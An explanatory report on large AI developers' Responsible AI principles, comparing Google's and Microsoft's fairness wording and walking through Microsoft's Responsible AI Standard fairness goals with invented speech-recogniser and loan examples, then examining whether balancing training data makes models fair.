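# Responsible AI principles of large developers: what they promise on data balance, fairness and political neutrality, and how far the promises have been tested

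## What are Responsible AI principles, and what kinds of promise do they contain?

Responsible AI principles are a company's published general statements of how it will build and use artificial intelligence. Microsoft's *Principles and approach* lists six: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. The fairness principle is one sentence, "AI systems should treat all people fairly", followed by a question about how a system might allocate opportunities, resources and information. Google has a similar set. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, devote much of their detail to how a model should answer.

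A sentence as general as Microsoft's doesn't commit anyone to a specific action. The details are in other documents, which differ considerably in what an outsider could hold the company to.

### Five kinds of document

A company largely decides how tightly its AI principles bind it. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) restates the seven objectives that Google adopted in 2018, along with four kinds of application it said it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. By February 2025 Google had updated the set around three themes (bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration), without needing anyone's permission. A regulator may be able to act against a company whose public statements deceive customers, and a customer can sue over a promise in a contract, but "treat all people fairly" is so vague that either would find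 it hard to enforce.

An internal standard is a company's more detailed set of rules for its own product teams. The main public example is the second version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (2022). Under its goal on quality of service, a team must name the groups at risk of worse service, choose metrics, set a maximum acceptable difference between groups, test the system, and rethink the design to try to narrow the gaps. Microsoft gives no figure for the acceptable difference, so each team picks its own. If a gap remains, the team documents any "justifiable factors" behind it, such as background noise in speech recognition, and tells customers. A team can therefore follow every step under this goal and still release a product that works worse for some people.

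Microsoft enforces the standard internally. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), a central Office of Responsible AI oversees reviews of high-impact uses, and a council under the company's president and chief technology officer meets quarterly. Outsiders have no such powers, and Microsoft offers the public copy of the 2022 text "as-is", adding, "You bear the risk of using it."

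A behaviour specification is a developer's published description of how its model should answer. OpenAI's specification, the Model Spec, ranks instructions by authority, so that some rules hold whatever a user or an outside software developer asks for, while others are defaults that they can change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the text as a target, usually zero to three months ahead of the models' current behaviour. OpenAI also acknowledges in the *Model Spec* (2025) that its production models do not yet fully reflect it. The company gives several reasons: training lags behind edits to the text, training sometimes teaches the wrong behaviour by accident, and no training covers every situation. A model can also produce the right answer in training for an unintended reason and then go wrong in a new situation. Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude’s Constitution*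 (2026), in which the company acknowledges that its training methods "remain imperfect and imprecise".

OpenAI's specification also includes promises about the company's own conduct. One is that it will never intentionally use system messages, the hidden instructions that accompany a conversation, to compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. This differs from a description of good answers, which sets a target for the model. If ChatGPT slants an answer, it has missed that target, and anyone with an account can look for slant by asking it questions. If OpenAI's staff wrote an instruction telling it to slant answers, the company would have broken its word. An outsider would probably need to see the instruction to prove that, and only OpenAI can fix either problem.

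The main commitments that AI developers have made to the US government have so far been voluntary. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would, among other things, test their systems internally and externally before release and share information about risks. Eight more companies joined that September (Akin Gump, *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies*, 2023). On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a new accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it creates no legally binding rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating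 ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up one of its terms as "police yourselves". If a company breaks such a commitment, the government can embarrass it or legislate. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reported that the White House was weighing whether to turn the accord into regulation.

Yearly transparency reports cover what a company says it has already done. Microsoft reports nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, and more than 450 reviews of what it calls Sensitive Uses, such as systems that prioritise access to healthcare. These counts are useful, since a principle would be empty if no reviews were done under it. But they measure procedure, and a company could double the number of reviews without making any product fairer. The company also chooses what to count, although laws have begun to limit that choice for some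 related documents. California, for example, now requires developers to publish information about training data.

### How the documents spread

Google adopted its principles in 2018, and Microsoft wrote the first version of its Standard in 2019. AI systems then typically did one job, such as transcribing speech or scoring an application, and a team could measure a system's errors for each group of people. Microsoft revised the Standard in 2022, largely for such systems, added requirements for generative AI in 2023, and has now rebuilt it. The new version sets separate duties for developing and deploying AI, and adds special requirements for cases such as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps.

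Developers needed another kind of document for chatbots, which write freely on any subject and have no single output to score. Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude in May 2023 and replaced it on 21 January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). The first version was a list of standalone principles, but Anthropic came to think that a model handles new situations better if the text also explains the reasons. OpenAI published its first Model Spec in 2024. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a section called "Seek the truth together", which says models should avoid steering users with an agenda. In 2025 and 2026, developers also published statements specifically about political neutrality.

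### Three kinds of unfairness

The 2022 Standard divides fairness into three goals, and the division is useful well beyond Microsoft.

A quality-of-service gap is a difference in how well a system works for different groups. For example, dictation software might mishear people with one accent far more often than people with another. Microsoft (2022) says the Standard records the approach the company took to improve its speech-to-text technology, which included collecting speech from the communities concerned and bringing in experts early.

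An allocation gap is a difference in the rate at which groups receive something important, such as a job, a loan or a hospital bed. Microsoft's guide to impact assessments gives the example of a system that predicts how long each patient will stay, so that a hospital can assign beds and staff. If the hospital gives priority to people with short predicted stays, and the system predicts longer stays for older patients, older patients will get beds less often, even if every prediction is correct.

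Representational harm is output that stereotypes, demeans or leaves out a group. When Google examined Imagen, its text-to-image model, it found a bias towards people with lighter skin and a tendency to show professions along Western gender stereotypes. The harm comes from the expectations people form after seeing many such pictures, which makes it harder to measure than the loss of a job or a loan. Microsoft's Standard requires teams to set numerical targets for gaps in service and allocation, but for stereotyping it requires only a plan for evaluating the risk. Microsoft concedes that methods for reducing this kind of harm are less advanced.

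### How two fair rules can conflict

In the hospital example, accurate predictions produced an unequal allocation. An invented example shows that this was not a coincidence. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans for two groups of 100 applicants. In group A, 60 people would repay; in group B, 30 would, perhaps because group B has lower incomes. The model works equally well for both groups, approving 80% of the people who would repay and mistakenly approving 20% of those who would not.

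| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Approved, and would repay | 48 | 24 |
| Approved, but would not repay | 8 | 14 |
| Total approved | 56 | 38 |

The model meets one reasonable definition of fairness because creditworthy people in both groups have the same 80% chance of a loan. It does not meet another definition, which requires the groups to get loans at equal rates, because 56% of group A gets loans compared with 38% of group B.

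The bank could approve 47 people in each group by withdrawing nine approvals in group A and adding nine in group B. If it picked those people at random, a creditworthy applicant would have about a 67% chance of a loan in group A and about 83% in group B. The two groups would then have equal numbers of approvals, but their creditworthy applicants would no longer have equal chances of a loan.

Better engineering will not remove the conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group that would repay, *t* the model's approval rate among those people, and *f* its approval rate among those who would not. The group's overall approval rate is *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, their overall approval rates differ by (*p*A − *p*B)(*t* − *f*), which here is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percentage points. The difference is zero only if the groups repay at the same rate or if *t* equals *f*,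 which means the model approves good borrowers no more often than bad ones. A more accurate model has a larger *t* − *f*, and so a wider gap in approvals.

Someone therefore has to choose a measure of fairness, and the choice depends on things outside the model, such as why group B repays less often and whether the bank ought to compensate for it. Microsoft's Standard sets goals of similar performance across groups and small differences in allocation rates, and a lending system could fall under both. It warns teams that narrowing a gap may appear to reduce performance and that it is "seldom clear" how to make such trade-offs, and it tells them to consult their attorney. If a company promises fairness without naming a measure, it can nearly always find one that its system meets.

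### Where a developer can act

Building a chatbot takes several stages, and a developer who wants fairer or more neutral answers can step in at any of them.

The earliest is the choice of data. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) lists filtering training data for quality among the company's requirements for models. The alternative is to use largely unfiltered data from the web, as Google's researchers did for their text-to-image models. They warned that such datasets often contain stereotypes and derogatory associations.

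In pretraining, the model goes through the whole dataset and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Binghamton University's *How AI Actually Works* notes that nobody supplies right answers at this stage and that it accounts for most of the computing cost. The model picks up whatever patterns the text contains, including undesirable ones. Because repeating pretraining is so expensive, developers tend to make corrections afterwards.

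Much of that correction happens in later training. The developer trains the model on carefully chosen examples. People then compare answers, and the model is trained to favour the ones they prefer. Anthropic also has Claude generate training material from its constitution, including rankings of possible responses. A behaviour specification has much of its effect during this training, and whoever writes the ranking rules or selects the raters strongly influences what counts as a fair answer.

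The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before the user's words. A developer can rewrite it in an afternoon without changing the model itself.

Filters are separate programs that block certain requests or outputs. In its early work on text-to-image models, Google at first blocked all pictures of people, even for its own staff, who complained that rival models allowed them. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces, confirmed that an existing face detector could catch the photorealistic ones, and allowed other images of people. This lowered the risk of deepfakes but not of stereotyping, because a filter for realistic faces doesn't affect who is shown as a doctor and who as a nurse. Google decided against a public release at that time.

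A test of the finished product shows only the combined effect of all these stages. If answers improve after a public complaint, the developer may have trained the model on new data or added one line to the system prompt. The added line would not help another company that builds on the same model with its own prompt.

### Four questions for the evidence

Work on gender errors by Google's translation team is a fairly complete example of applying AI principles. Spanish often leaves out the subject pronoun, so a program translating into English has to work out whether to use "he" or "she". The team built a test set from Wikipedia biographies and asked for a review under Google's AI principles. A model that used the surrounding sentences made 67% fewer gender errors than models that translated one sentence at a time. Whether the principles led to this improvement depends on four separate questions.

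1. Did the company promise something? Google had promised to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, though without naming an error rate or a date.
2. Did it follow a procedure? By its own account it did. Reviewers examined the choice of biographies and advised the team to publish a description of how it had made the dataset.
3. Did the measured result improve? It did, on a test that the same team had designed. The yardstick matters here. OpenAI says of its own rising scores for compliance with the Model Spec that they partly reflect its judging older models by newer rules.
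4. Did the promise cause the improvement? Google's account does not settle this. Context makes translations better in general, and a company with a translation product has every reason to use it, principles or no principles. Evidence of cause would have to come from a comparison, for instance with similar products whose makers had promised nothing, or from records showing that the team changed course because of the review.

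## What do the principle sets promise about fairness and training data?

Google and Microsoft both promise fairness. Google has rewritten its promise once, and comparing the two versions shows what it removed. Microsoft makes its public promise in one sentence and gives the details in its Responsible AI Standard, whose 2022 edition is freely available.

### Google's wording in 2018 and 2025

Google announced seven AI principles in 2018 and called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". The second was to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, and only one of the three sentences explaining it contained a promise.

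In the opening sentence, Google wrote in 2018 that algorithms and datasets "can reflect, reinforce, or reduce unfair biases". Suppose a company's managers have turned down qualified women for years. A dataset of their decisions reflects the bias, and a model that learns from those decisions and then screens new applicants reinforces it. If someone reassessed the old applications without seeing the names, the corrected dataset might reduce the bias. Google recognised that data can both cause unfairness and help to correct it, but did not promise to inspect its datasets, fill gaps in them or describe them to anyone.

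Google then conceded that telling fair biases from unfair ones is "not always simple" and that the distinction differs between cultures. That is true, but it also leaves Google to decide which biases count as unfair.

Google ended with a promise to "seek to avoid unjust impacts on people", particularly impacts related to sensitive traits. After the words "such as", it gave nine examples: political belief, religious belief, race, ethnicity, nationality, gender, sexual orientation, ability and income. "Such as" leaves room for other traits, including age and native language. "Seek to" makes this a promise of effort, so a bad result would not necessarily break it.

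Political belief is the item on the list that matters most for chatbots. Google's wording would clearly cover a hiring tool that marked down applicants for volunteering with a political party. It is less clear whether the wording covers a chatbot that gives every user the same slanted account of a tax policy, because the chatbot treats all its users alike. Developers' later statements on neutrality deal with such answers.

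The version Google adopted in February 2025 is much shorter on this subject. Google's *AI Principles* commit the company to design, testing, monitoring and safeguards that "mitigate unintended or harmful outcomes and avoid unfair bias". The clause was still in place on 24 September 2026, according to *Avoid unfair bias in AI systems* (2026), a record from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' published terms.

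Google's 2025 fairness wording omits datasets, the list of traits and the concession about culture. It also describes work that Google does, whereas the 2018 wording described an outcome for people, the absence of unjust impacts. Someone who got worse service because of their nationality could have quoted the 2018 sentence almost word for word in a complaint. Under the 2025 clause, they would have to argue that Google's testing had not been rigorous, which is hard to do from outside the company. Google also said in 2018 that its systems would provide opportunities for feedback, explanation and appeal. The nearest 2025 clause mentions "feedback mechanisms" but not appeal.

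The newer wording is easier to check, because Google either tests a product for bias or it doesn't, whereas it could always claim to have been seeking to avoid injustice. The shorter principle also doesn't show that Google's staff do less, since Google describes its procedures elsewhere. Digital Watch's *Google outlines progress in responsible AI development* reports that the company's latest progress report sets out several layers of oversight throughout a system's life. Neither version of the principle set a numerical standard. In 2025 critics lost wording they could cite against Google, which matters less than losing an enforceable duty would have.

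### How the texts compare

Under Microsoft's fairness principle, AI systems should treat all people fairly. Under its inclusiveness principle, they should "engage all people, regardless of their backgrounds". Neither principle names any particular group, and the fairness principle doesn't mention data. Microsoft edited its responsible AI page in September 2026, but only to point to a new yearly report and blog post, according to ConductAtlas' *Microsoft Responsible AI Standard* (2026), and the principles didn't change.

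The table compares these texts with the 2022 Standard. It covers only the fairness and data provisions of each.

| | Training data | Groups | Measure | Threshold | Publication of results | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Mentioned as a source of bias | Nine traits listed | None | None | None | None |
| Google, 2025 | None | None | None | None | None | None |
| Microsoft, current principle | None | "All people" | None | None | None | None |
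| Microsoft, 2022 Standard | Teams must assess it and fill gaps | Each team chooses | Each team chooses | Each team sets its own | Partly, to customers | None |

An outsider could not show that Google or Microsoft had failed to meet any of the three principles, because none of them includes a criterion for failure. A product can fail the Standard, but the people who build the product also write the test, and nobody outside the company has to look at the result.

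### What a team must do about data

Microsoft groups the Standard's goals under letters, including A for accountability, F for fairness and RS for reliability and safety. Most goals have numbered requirements that teams must follow, and many also have recommendations, which mostly suggest tools and people to consult. The goals on privacy, security and accessibility only refer teams to separate company standards and policies.

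Goal A4, on data, applies to every AI system at the company. Microsoft divides it into five steps:

1. The team writes down what data the system needs, given its intended uses, the people it affects and the places where Microsoft will offer it (A4.1).
2. It sets out how it will collect and process the data, including labelling and cleaning (A4.2).
3. If it plans to train on existing datasets, it assesses whether they are large enough and suitable (A4.3).
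4. It chooses a method for evaluating data against the needs it wrote down at the start (A4.4).
5. It evaluates every dataset by that method and records the results (A4.5).

Suppose a team wants to sell dictation software in Scotland and India and already has a large collection of American radio broadcasts. A4 would require the team to record that it needs Scottish and Indian speakers and that the broadcasts don't supply them. This is useful because the team could otherwise train on whatever it had. But Microsoft does not say under this goal what the team must do about an unsuitable dataset, and it does not require the team to show the record to anyone outside.

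One of the reliability goals goes further, requiring teams to evaluate whether their training and test data represent the intended uses and a suitable range of operating conditions (RS1.2), and to include the outcome in the documentation they give customers (RS1.9). A customer should therefore be able to learn whether the recordings included noisy rooms, but Microsoft has no matching rule that would let the customer learn how many of the speakers were Scottish.

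A4 is also easier to apply to narrow products than to general ones. The team behind a dictation product can list its users and markets. But people ask a general chatbot about almost anything, in many languages, so a list of its data needs would be either endless or too vague to check a dataset against.

### The quality-of-service rules, step by step

Goal F1 covers quality-of-service gaps, but only those that Microsoft "can remedy by building the system differently". The limit is sensible because a software team can't give its customers better microphones, but it also gives a team its first chance to argue that a gap is not its responsibility.

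The team first identifies the groups at risk of worse service and ranks them by priority (F1.1). It has to consider groups defined by a single factor, such as age, and by a combination of factors. Combinations matter because a recogniser can do well on average for women and for older people but still do badly for older women.

F1.2 is the strongest sentence about training data in any of these texts. The team must evaluate how well all its datasets include the groups it has identified "and collect data to close gaps". This duty applies even if no test has shown that the product works badly for anyone.

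But Microsoft doesn't define a gap, and the definition makes an enormous difference to the work. Suppose a team has 10,000 hours of recorded speech. Speakers with one accent supply 200 of those hours, and they make up 10% of the product's likely users. To bring their share of the recordings up to their share of the users, the team needs about 889 more hours. To have as many hours from them as from everyone else combined, it needs 9,600. The team might also say that the gap closes when the recogniser works well enough for these speakers, and then it could find the number only by training and testing repeatedly. Any of these would be a fair reading of F1.2. (Whether the extra hours would make the product fairer is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

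Microsoft recommends, but does not require, that teams describe the representation of each group in a datasheet, a document that describes a dataset's contents. A team can meet Microsoft's requirement by recording its work in another form, for internal readers only.

The team then decides which parts of the system to test in addition to the whole, which metrics to use and what data to test on (F1.3). Next it sets what Microsoft calls Responsible Release Criteria (F1.4). For each metric, the team writes down "any" minimum level of performance that every group should reach and the largest difference it will accept between groups. The team must set the maximum difference, but the word "any" suggests that the minimum is optional.

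A team may express that difference in absolute or relative terms, and the choice can decide the result. If a speech recogniser gets 10% of words wrong for group A and 19% for group B, the absolute difference is 9 percentage points, but group B's error rate is 90% higher in relative terms. If the team counts the words the recogniser gets right, the figures are 90% and 81%, and group B's is only 10% lower. With a maximum relative difference of 15%, the same recogniser would fail on error rate and pass on accuracy.

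### An invented speech recogniser

Suppose the team uses error rates and the absolute differences between them. It decides that no group's error rate should exceed 15% and that no two groups' rates should differ by more than 5 percentage points. It then runs the test (F1.5). Group A has an error rate of 10%, which is within the 15% limit. Group B's rate is 19%, which is 4 points over the limit, and the 9-point gap between the groups is 4 points wider than allowed.

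The team must now reassess the design of the system (F1.6). Microsoft lists the training data, the features (the input properties the model uses), the objective function (the quantity that training tries to reduce) and the training algorithm as things to reconsider. The team could collect more recordings from group B. It could also change the objective function so that mistakes on group B's speech count for more, though this might make the system work less well for group A. Microsoft tells teams to consult their attorney about this kind of trade-off.

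If the team collected the recordings and retrained the model, and errors fell to 9% for group A and 16% for group B, the recogniser would work better for both groups. But the 16% error rate would still be above the ceiling, and the 7-point gap would still be above the maximum.

At this point the team can turn to F1.7, under which it identifies and documents any "justifiable factors" behind the shortfall. Background noise is Microsoft's own example for speech. Suppose the team finds that the recogniser gets 8% of words wrong in quiet places and 18% in noisy ones, and that these figures are the same for both groups. Group A's speakers use the product in noisy places 10% of the time, and group B's speakers 80% of the time, perhaps because more of them work in kitchens and warehouses. The overall error rates follow from this:

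- Group A: 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 18% = 9%
- Group B: 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 18% = 16%

Noise explains the whole gap, so in a sense the recogniser treats the two groups identically, but group B's speakers still have to correct 16 words in every 100. The noise justifies the gap only if Microsoft could not build a recogniser that copes with noise better. If it could, F1 is supposed to cover the gap. Microsoft does not say how strong the evidence for a justifiable factor has to be, or who decides whether it is good enough.

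The team could also use the reliability rules to avoid the problem. Under RS1.4, teams define acceptable ranges for operating conditions and an acceptable error rate within those ranges. The team could declare that the product is for quiet places, where both groups would have an error rate of 8%. Most of group B's actual use would then fall outside the declared range.

The team then documents its results and decides how often to repeat the test (F1.8). It must also publish information for customers about groups that may fall short of the minimum, gaps that may exceed the maximum, and the factors that account for them (F1.9). For a platform service that outside customers build on, this information goes into a Transparency Note, Microsoft's public description of a system and its limits. Because the rule only requires information "about" the gaps, a team could arguably comply without publishing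 any error rates.

All of this depends on the targets the team chose at the start. The table shows how the recogniser would do under those targets and under looser ones (a ceiling of 20% and a maximum gap of 10 points). In the last row, the team has made the product worse for group A.

| | Group A errors | Group B errors | Gap | 15% ceiling, 5-point gap | 20% ceiling, 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
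| First test | 10% | 19% | 9 points | Fails both | Passes both |
| After retraining | 9% | 16% | 7 points | Fails both | Passes both |
| Group A made worse | 15% | 15% | None | Passes both | Passes both |

Under the looser targets, the recogniser passes at the first attempt. F1.6 would still require the team to work on reducing the difference, since Microsoft wants teams to minimise all differences and to pay "particular attention" to those above the maximum. But F1.9 would not require the team to tell customers about the difference, even though the product gets nearly twice as many words wrong for group B.

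Microsoft has a reasonable case for letting teams set their own targets, because an error rate that is harmless in video game captions could be dangerous in a doctor's dictated notes. But this doesn't explain why teams are allowed to keep their targets private.

The last row of the table shows that a team can satisfy a rule about gaps by serving the better-off group worse. In this example, the team would pass both tests that way. The ceiling limits the damage only if the team has set one.

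### Could the team release it anyway?

Nothing in F1.1 to F1.9 forbids a release. By contrast, the team behind one of Microsoft's customer-service agents halts deployment if the agent misses its quality thresholds for safety and for sticking to its sources, according to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026).

The 2022 Standard is also stricter about missed targets under some of its other goals than under F1. If a system misses its release criteria for human oversight (A5.7) or for how well people can interpret its output (T1.6), the team must consult its reviewers and write a plan for managing the shortfall until the team can close it. F1 does not include this step. A similar rule applies after release, when a system "no longer" meets a target that the team is monitoring (RS3.6), but that wording fits a system that once met the target better than one that never did.

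Someone at Microsoft could still stop the recogniser. Reviewers must check its impact assessment again before each new stage of release (A1.3), and teams must refer unresolved problems to the Office of Responsible AI (RS3.9). If evidence shows that a system is not fit for one of its intended uses, Microsoft's options include fixing the problem and withdrawing the system (A3.7). A fairness gap would trigger A3.7 only if the team's definition of "fit" included how well the system works for each group. Much therefore depends on whether a particular reviewer objects, and outsiders don't see those discussions.

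### How the rules for allocation and stereotyping differ

Goal F2 covers allocation gaps, and goal F3 covers representational harm. Both have steps similar to those of F1, but Microsoft asks for different things at several steps.

| | F1: quality of service | F2: allocation | F3: stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Systems that may work worse for some groups | Systems that directly affect access to resources in seven fields | Systems that describe or depict people |
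| What the team compares | Performance, such as error rates | Rates at which groups receive something | No set measure |
| Must check datasets for groups and fill gaps | Yes | Yes | No |
| Targets | Maximum gap, and any minimum level | Maximum gap | None |
| Justifiable factors | Yes, with examples | Yes, without examples | Not mentioned |
| What customers learn | Gaps that may exceed the target | Any remaining difference | The risks to each group |

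The seven fields in F2 are finance, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance and social welfare. The system's output must "directly affect" who gets what. A program that ranks job applicants would qualify. It is less clear whether a chatbot that only summarised their applications for a recruiter would, although a slanted summary could also keep someone from getting a job.

F2 is stricter than F1 about disclosure because teams have to tell customers about any remaining difference in allocation rates, whatever target they set. In the previous section's invented bank example, the customer documents would have to include the 18-point difference in approvals even if the team had decided to accept 20 points. But F2 also allows justifiable factors, and Microsoft gives no examples of them here. The bank could point out that the groups repay at different rates, which accounts for the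 entire difference. It would then have met the goal of minimising disparities without reducing the difference.

F3 matters most for chatbots and image generators, because they constantly describe and depict people, but it is also the goal that contains the least about data. Teams must reconsider their choice of training data if they want to reduce stereotyping (F3.5), but F3 has no equivalent of F1.2, so it doesn't require them to check whether groups are missing from the datasets or to collect any data. The general duties in A4 still apply, and so does F1 if, for example, a chatbot gives worse answers in one dialect than in another. But a team that builds an image generator and looks only at F3 could evaluate thousands of pictures without counting who appears in the training data. Even counting might not be enough, because a dataset could have equal numbers of men and women and still show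 nearly all the nurses as women.

All three fairness goals refer to demographic groups. Microsoft's recommendations mention age, gender identity and ancestry, but the Standard has no equivalent to political belief, which is on Google's 2018 list. A team could therefore complete every step of F1, F2 and F3 without asking whether its training data leaned left or right.

### The Standard that Microsoft rebuilt in 2026

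Microsoft announced on 2 September 2026 that it had revised these rules (Mitchell, 2026, *Microsoft revamps responsible AI rules amid agentic risks*). More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the new version, and the company compared it with more than 100 laws and proposed laws.

Under the new Standard, Microsoft has developer duties for technology it builds and deployer duties for other companies' AI applications that it uses or offers. The developer duties differ for models, platform services on which customers build, and finished applications. Core requirements apply throughout, and the special requirements cover agents and emotionally sensitive conversations. Employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and an automated process then directs them to the relevant requirements. Microsoft plans to update the requirements regularly, so an outsider who wants to hold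 the company to them will need to know which version was in force.

The description covers this structure in detail but fairness only briefly. Neither the yearly report nor the accompanying blog post, Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), links to the text of the new Standard or explains what became of F1, F2 and F3. The company's principles page still offers "The Microsoft Responsible AI Standard" without a version number. Microsoft's account therefore does not show whether a team must still collect data to close gaps or set a maximum difference between groups.

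Some details in the report suggest that Microsoft still addresses fairness. The Standard still falls under the company's six principles, which include fairness. The company has added tests for "fair representation of people" to its internal benchmarking platform, and it cites two recent research papers on how to measure representational harm. Its agent for office work, Copilot Cowork, refuses requests to profile people by protected characteristics.

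However, none of the report's seven case studies gives results for separate demographic groups. The most telling case study covers MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, which generate pictures from written descriptions and are obvious candidates for F3. Yet the developers identified explicit violence, nudity and danger to children as the key risks. Their work on the training data consisted of removing harmful material, whereas F1.2 is about adding people who are missing. In the study of Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, the main risks were unreliable sources and missing information about the user. The team consulted people from different socio-economic backgrounds before release, but the study does not report whether the answers were equally good for all of them.

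The omissions suggest that fairness between groups was not what Microsoft most wanted to show in 2026. Microsoft reports that its measurements put particular emphasis on psychological harm, offensive hacking and products that malfunction. The omissions don't show that Microsoft dropped the fairness goals, because a company chooses case studies to illustrate its newest work, and a team may well have run tests that the report leaves out.

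Language is the main exception. Microsoft acknowledges that AI works less consistently in the languages billions of people rely on most than it does in English. Its response resembles F1.2 on a large scale. It is helping to run a $5.5 million open call for work on language data and models, and it has developed a method for adapting existing models to languages with little data. The report describes "measurable gains" for Chichewa, Inuktitut and Māori but doesn't give the figures. Microsoft has also launched a public leaderboard for speech recognition that initially covers 39 African languages. The leaderboard lets outsiders compare systems on the same test, which the 2022 rules did not, but it doesn't set a minimum score for Microsoft to release a product.

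"We cannot meaningfully assess progress if every organization measures AI risks differently," Microsoft wrote in its blog post, which also describes shared benchmarks for performance in different languages. The same objection applies within Microsoft if every product team picks its own groups, metric and maximum gap, as the 2022 Standard allowed. The company would then struggle to tell whether its products were becoming fairer from year to year.

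Until the new text is public, the best evidence of what it requires may be the documents that teams write for customers. Microsoft published 20 new "cards" for applications and platform services between January 2026 and the release of its report, covering what each product can do, its limitations and its safeguards. If the duty in F1.9 is still in force, such cards should identify for customers the groups that a product serves less well.

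## Does balancing the training data make a model fair?

Balancing the training data often helps groups that a model serves badly, but it is rarely enough to make the model fair. A developer can collect more examples from a group, repeat or discard existing ones, or give some examples more weight in training. In its 2022 Standard, Microsoft asked teams only for the first of these, collecting data to close gaps. How much balancing helps depends on why the model does badly for the group.

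### Why small groups get worse results

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a measure of how wrong its outputs are, averaged over all the examples. Each group's average loss counts toward the overall average in proportion to the group's share of the data. If a group supplies 10% of the examples, a change in its average loss moves the overall average by a tenth as much.

Suppose group A supplies 90% of the recordings used to train a speech recogniser and group B supplies 10%. An adjustment to the model would lower A's average loss by 0.02 and raise B's by 0.10. The average loss over all recordings would change by 0.9 × (−0.02) + 0.1 × 0.10 = −0.008, so training would make the adjustment, even though B's loss would rise by five times as much as A's would fall. If each group supplied half the recordings, the overall average would rise by 0.04 and training would not make the adjustment.

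A toy model shows how strongly the balance of the data can affect the result. Suppose the recogniser has a single setting, *x*, which is ideal for A at 0 and for B at 1, and each group's loss is the square of the setting's distance from its ideal. If B's share of the data is *p*, training minimises (1 − *p*)*x*² + *p*(1 − *x*)², which happens at *x* = *p*. If B's share is 10%, the setting is 0.1, close to A's ideal.

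The developer can correct this by reweighting, which means multiplying the loss on each of B's examples by some number.

| Weight on B's examples | Setting | A's loss | B's loss | Average loss for all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A weight of 9 gives the groups equal results but nearly triples the average loss. The reweighting adds no information and only moves errors from one group to the other.

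Real models have billions of settings, so a large recogniser can learn to tell the two accents apart and handle each one properly, without compromising between them. B's problem is then too little data, because 1,000 hours of speech may not contain enough examples of how B's speakers pronounce less common words. Counting the same hours nine times doesn't add the missing pronunciations.

Resampling changes the mix of examples instead of their weights. With 9,000 hours from A and 1,000 from B, the developer could use each of B's recordings nine times, or discard 8,000 of A's hours, leaving 1,000 from each group. Recording another 8,000 hours from B would cost much more, but only that option would add new information.

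### Sampling languages

The shares can be far more uneven for languages. A common compromise is to sample each language in proportion to *n*^α, where *n* is the amount of text available and α is a number between 0 and 1. An α of 1 keeps the natural shares, and an α of 0 gives every language the same share.

Suppose a developer has 990 billion tokens in one language and 10 billion in another, a ratio of 99 to 1. With α = 0.3, the ratio becomes 99^0.3 to 1, or about 3.97 to 1, so the shares are roughly 80% and 20%. The table shows the trade-off in a training run of 1,000 billion tokens.

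| α | Large language's share | Small language's share | Passes through the small language's text | Large language's text left unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% | 1 | None |
| 0.5 | 91% | 9% | 9 | 8% |
| 0.3 | 80% | 20% | 20 | 19% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50 | 49% |

A little repetition may be harmless. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that seeing an example twice helps a model about as much as seeing a new one, if training is still some way from finished. But over twenty passes, the model gains less from each one and may start to memorise the text. The developer also gives up a fifth of the large language's text, which may make the model slightly worse for that language's speakers.

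### Equal numbers of men and women

Equal counts may not make a model fair, even if the developer has plenty of examples. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) tested this on photographs from COCO, which labels objects, and imSitu, which labels activities. In imSitu, women appeared cooking twice as often as men, and an earlier model trained on similar data predicted cooking for women three times as often as for men.

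To measure such effects, the team trained a second program to guess whether a picture showed a man or a woman from its labels alone. If the labels had nothing to do with gender, the program would be right half the time. The team then had a program guess from the recognition model's outputs instead. If these guesses were right more often than guesses from labels with as many random mistakes as the model made, the model had amplified the link with gender.

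The team next discarded pictures until each label went with men and women about equally often, and trained the recognition model again.

| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of men / women | 16,225 / 6,601 | 3,078 / 3,078 | 14,199 / 10,102 | 7,342 / 7,342 |
| Gender guessed correctly from labels | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
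| Gender guessed correctly from outputs | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Amplification, in points | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |
| Recognition score (mean average precision) | 58.2 | 48.2 | 41.0 | 34.6 |

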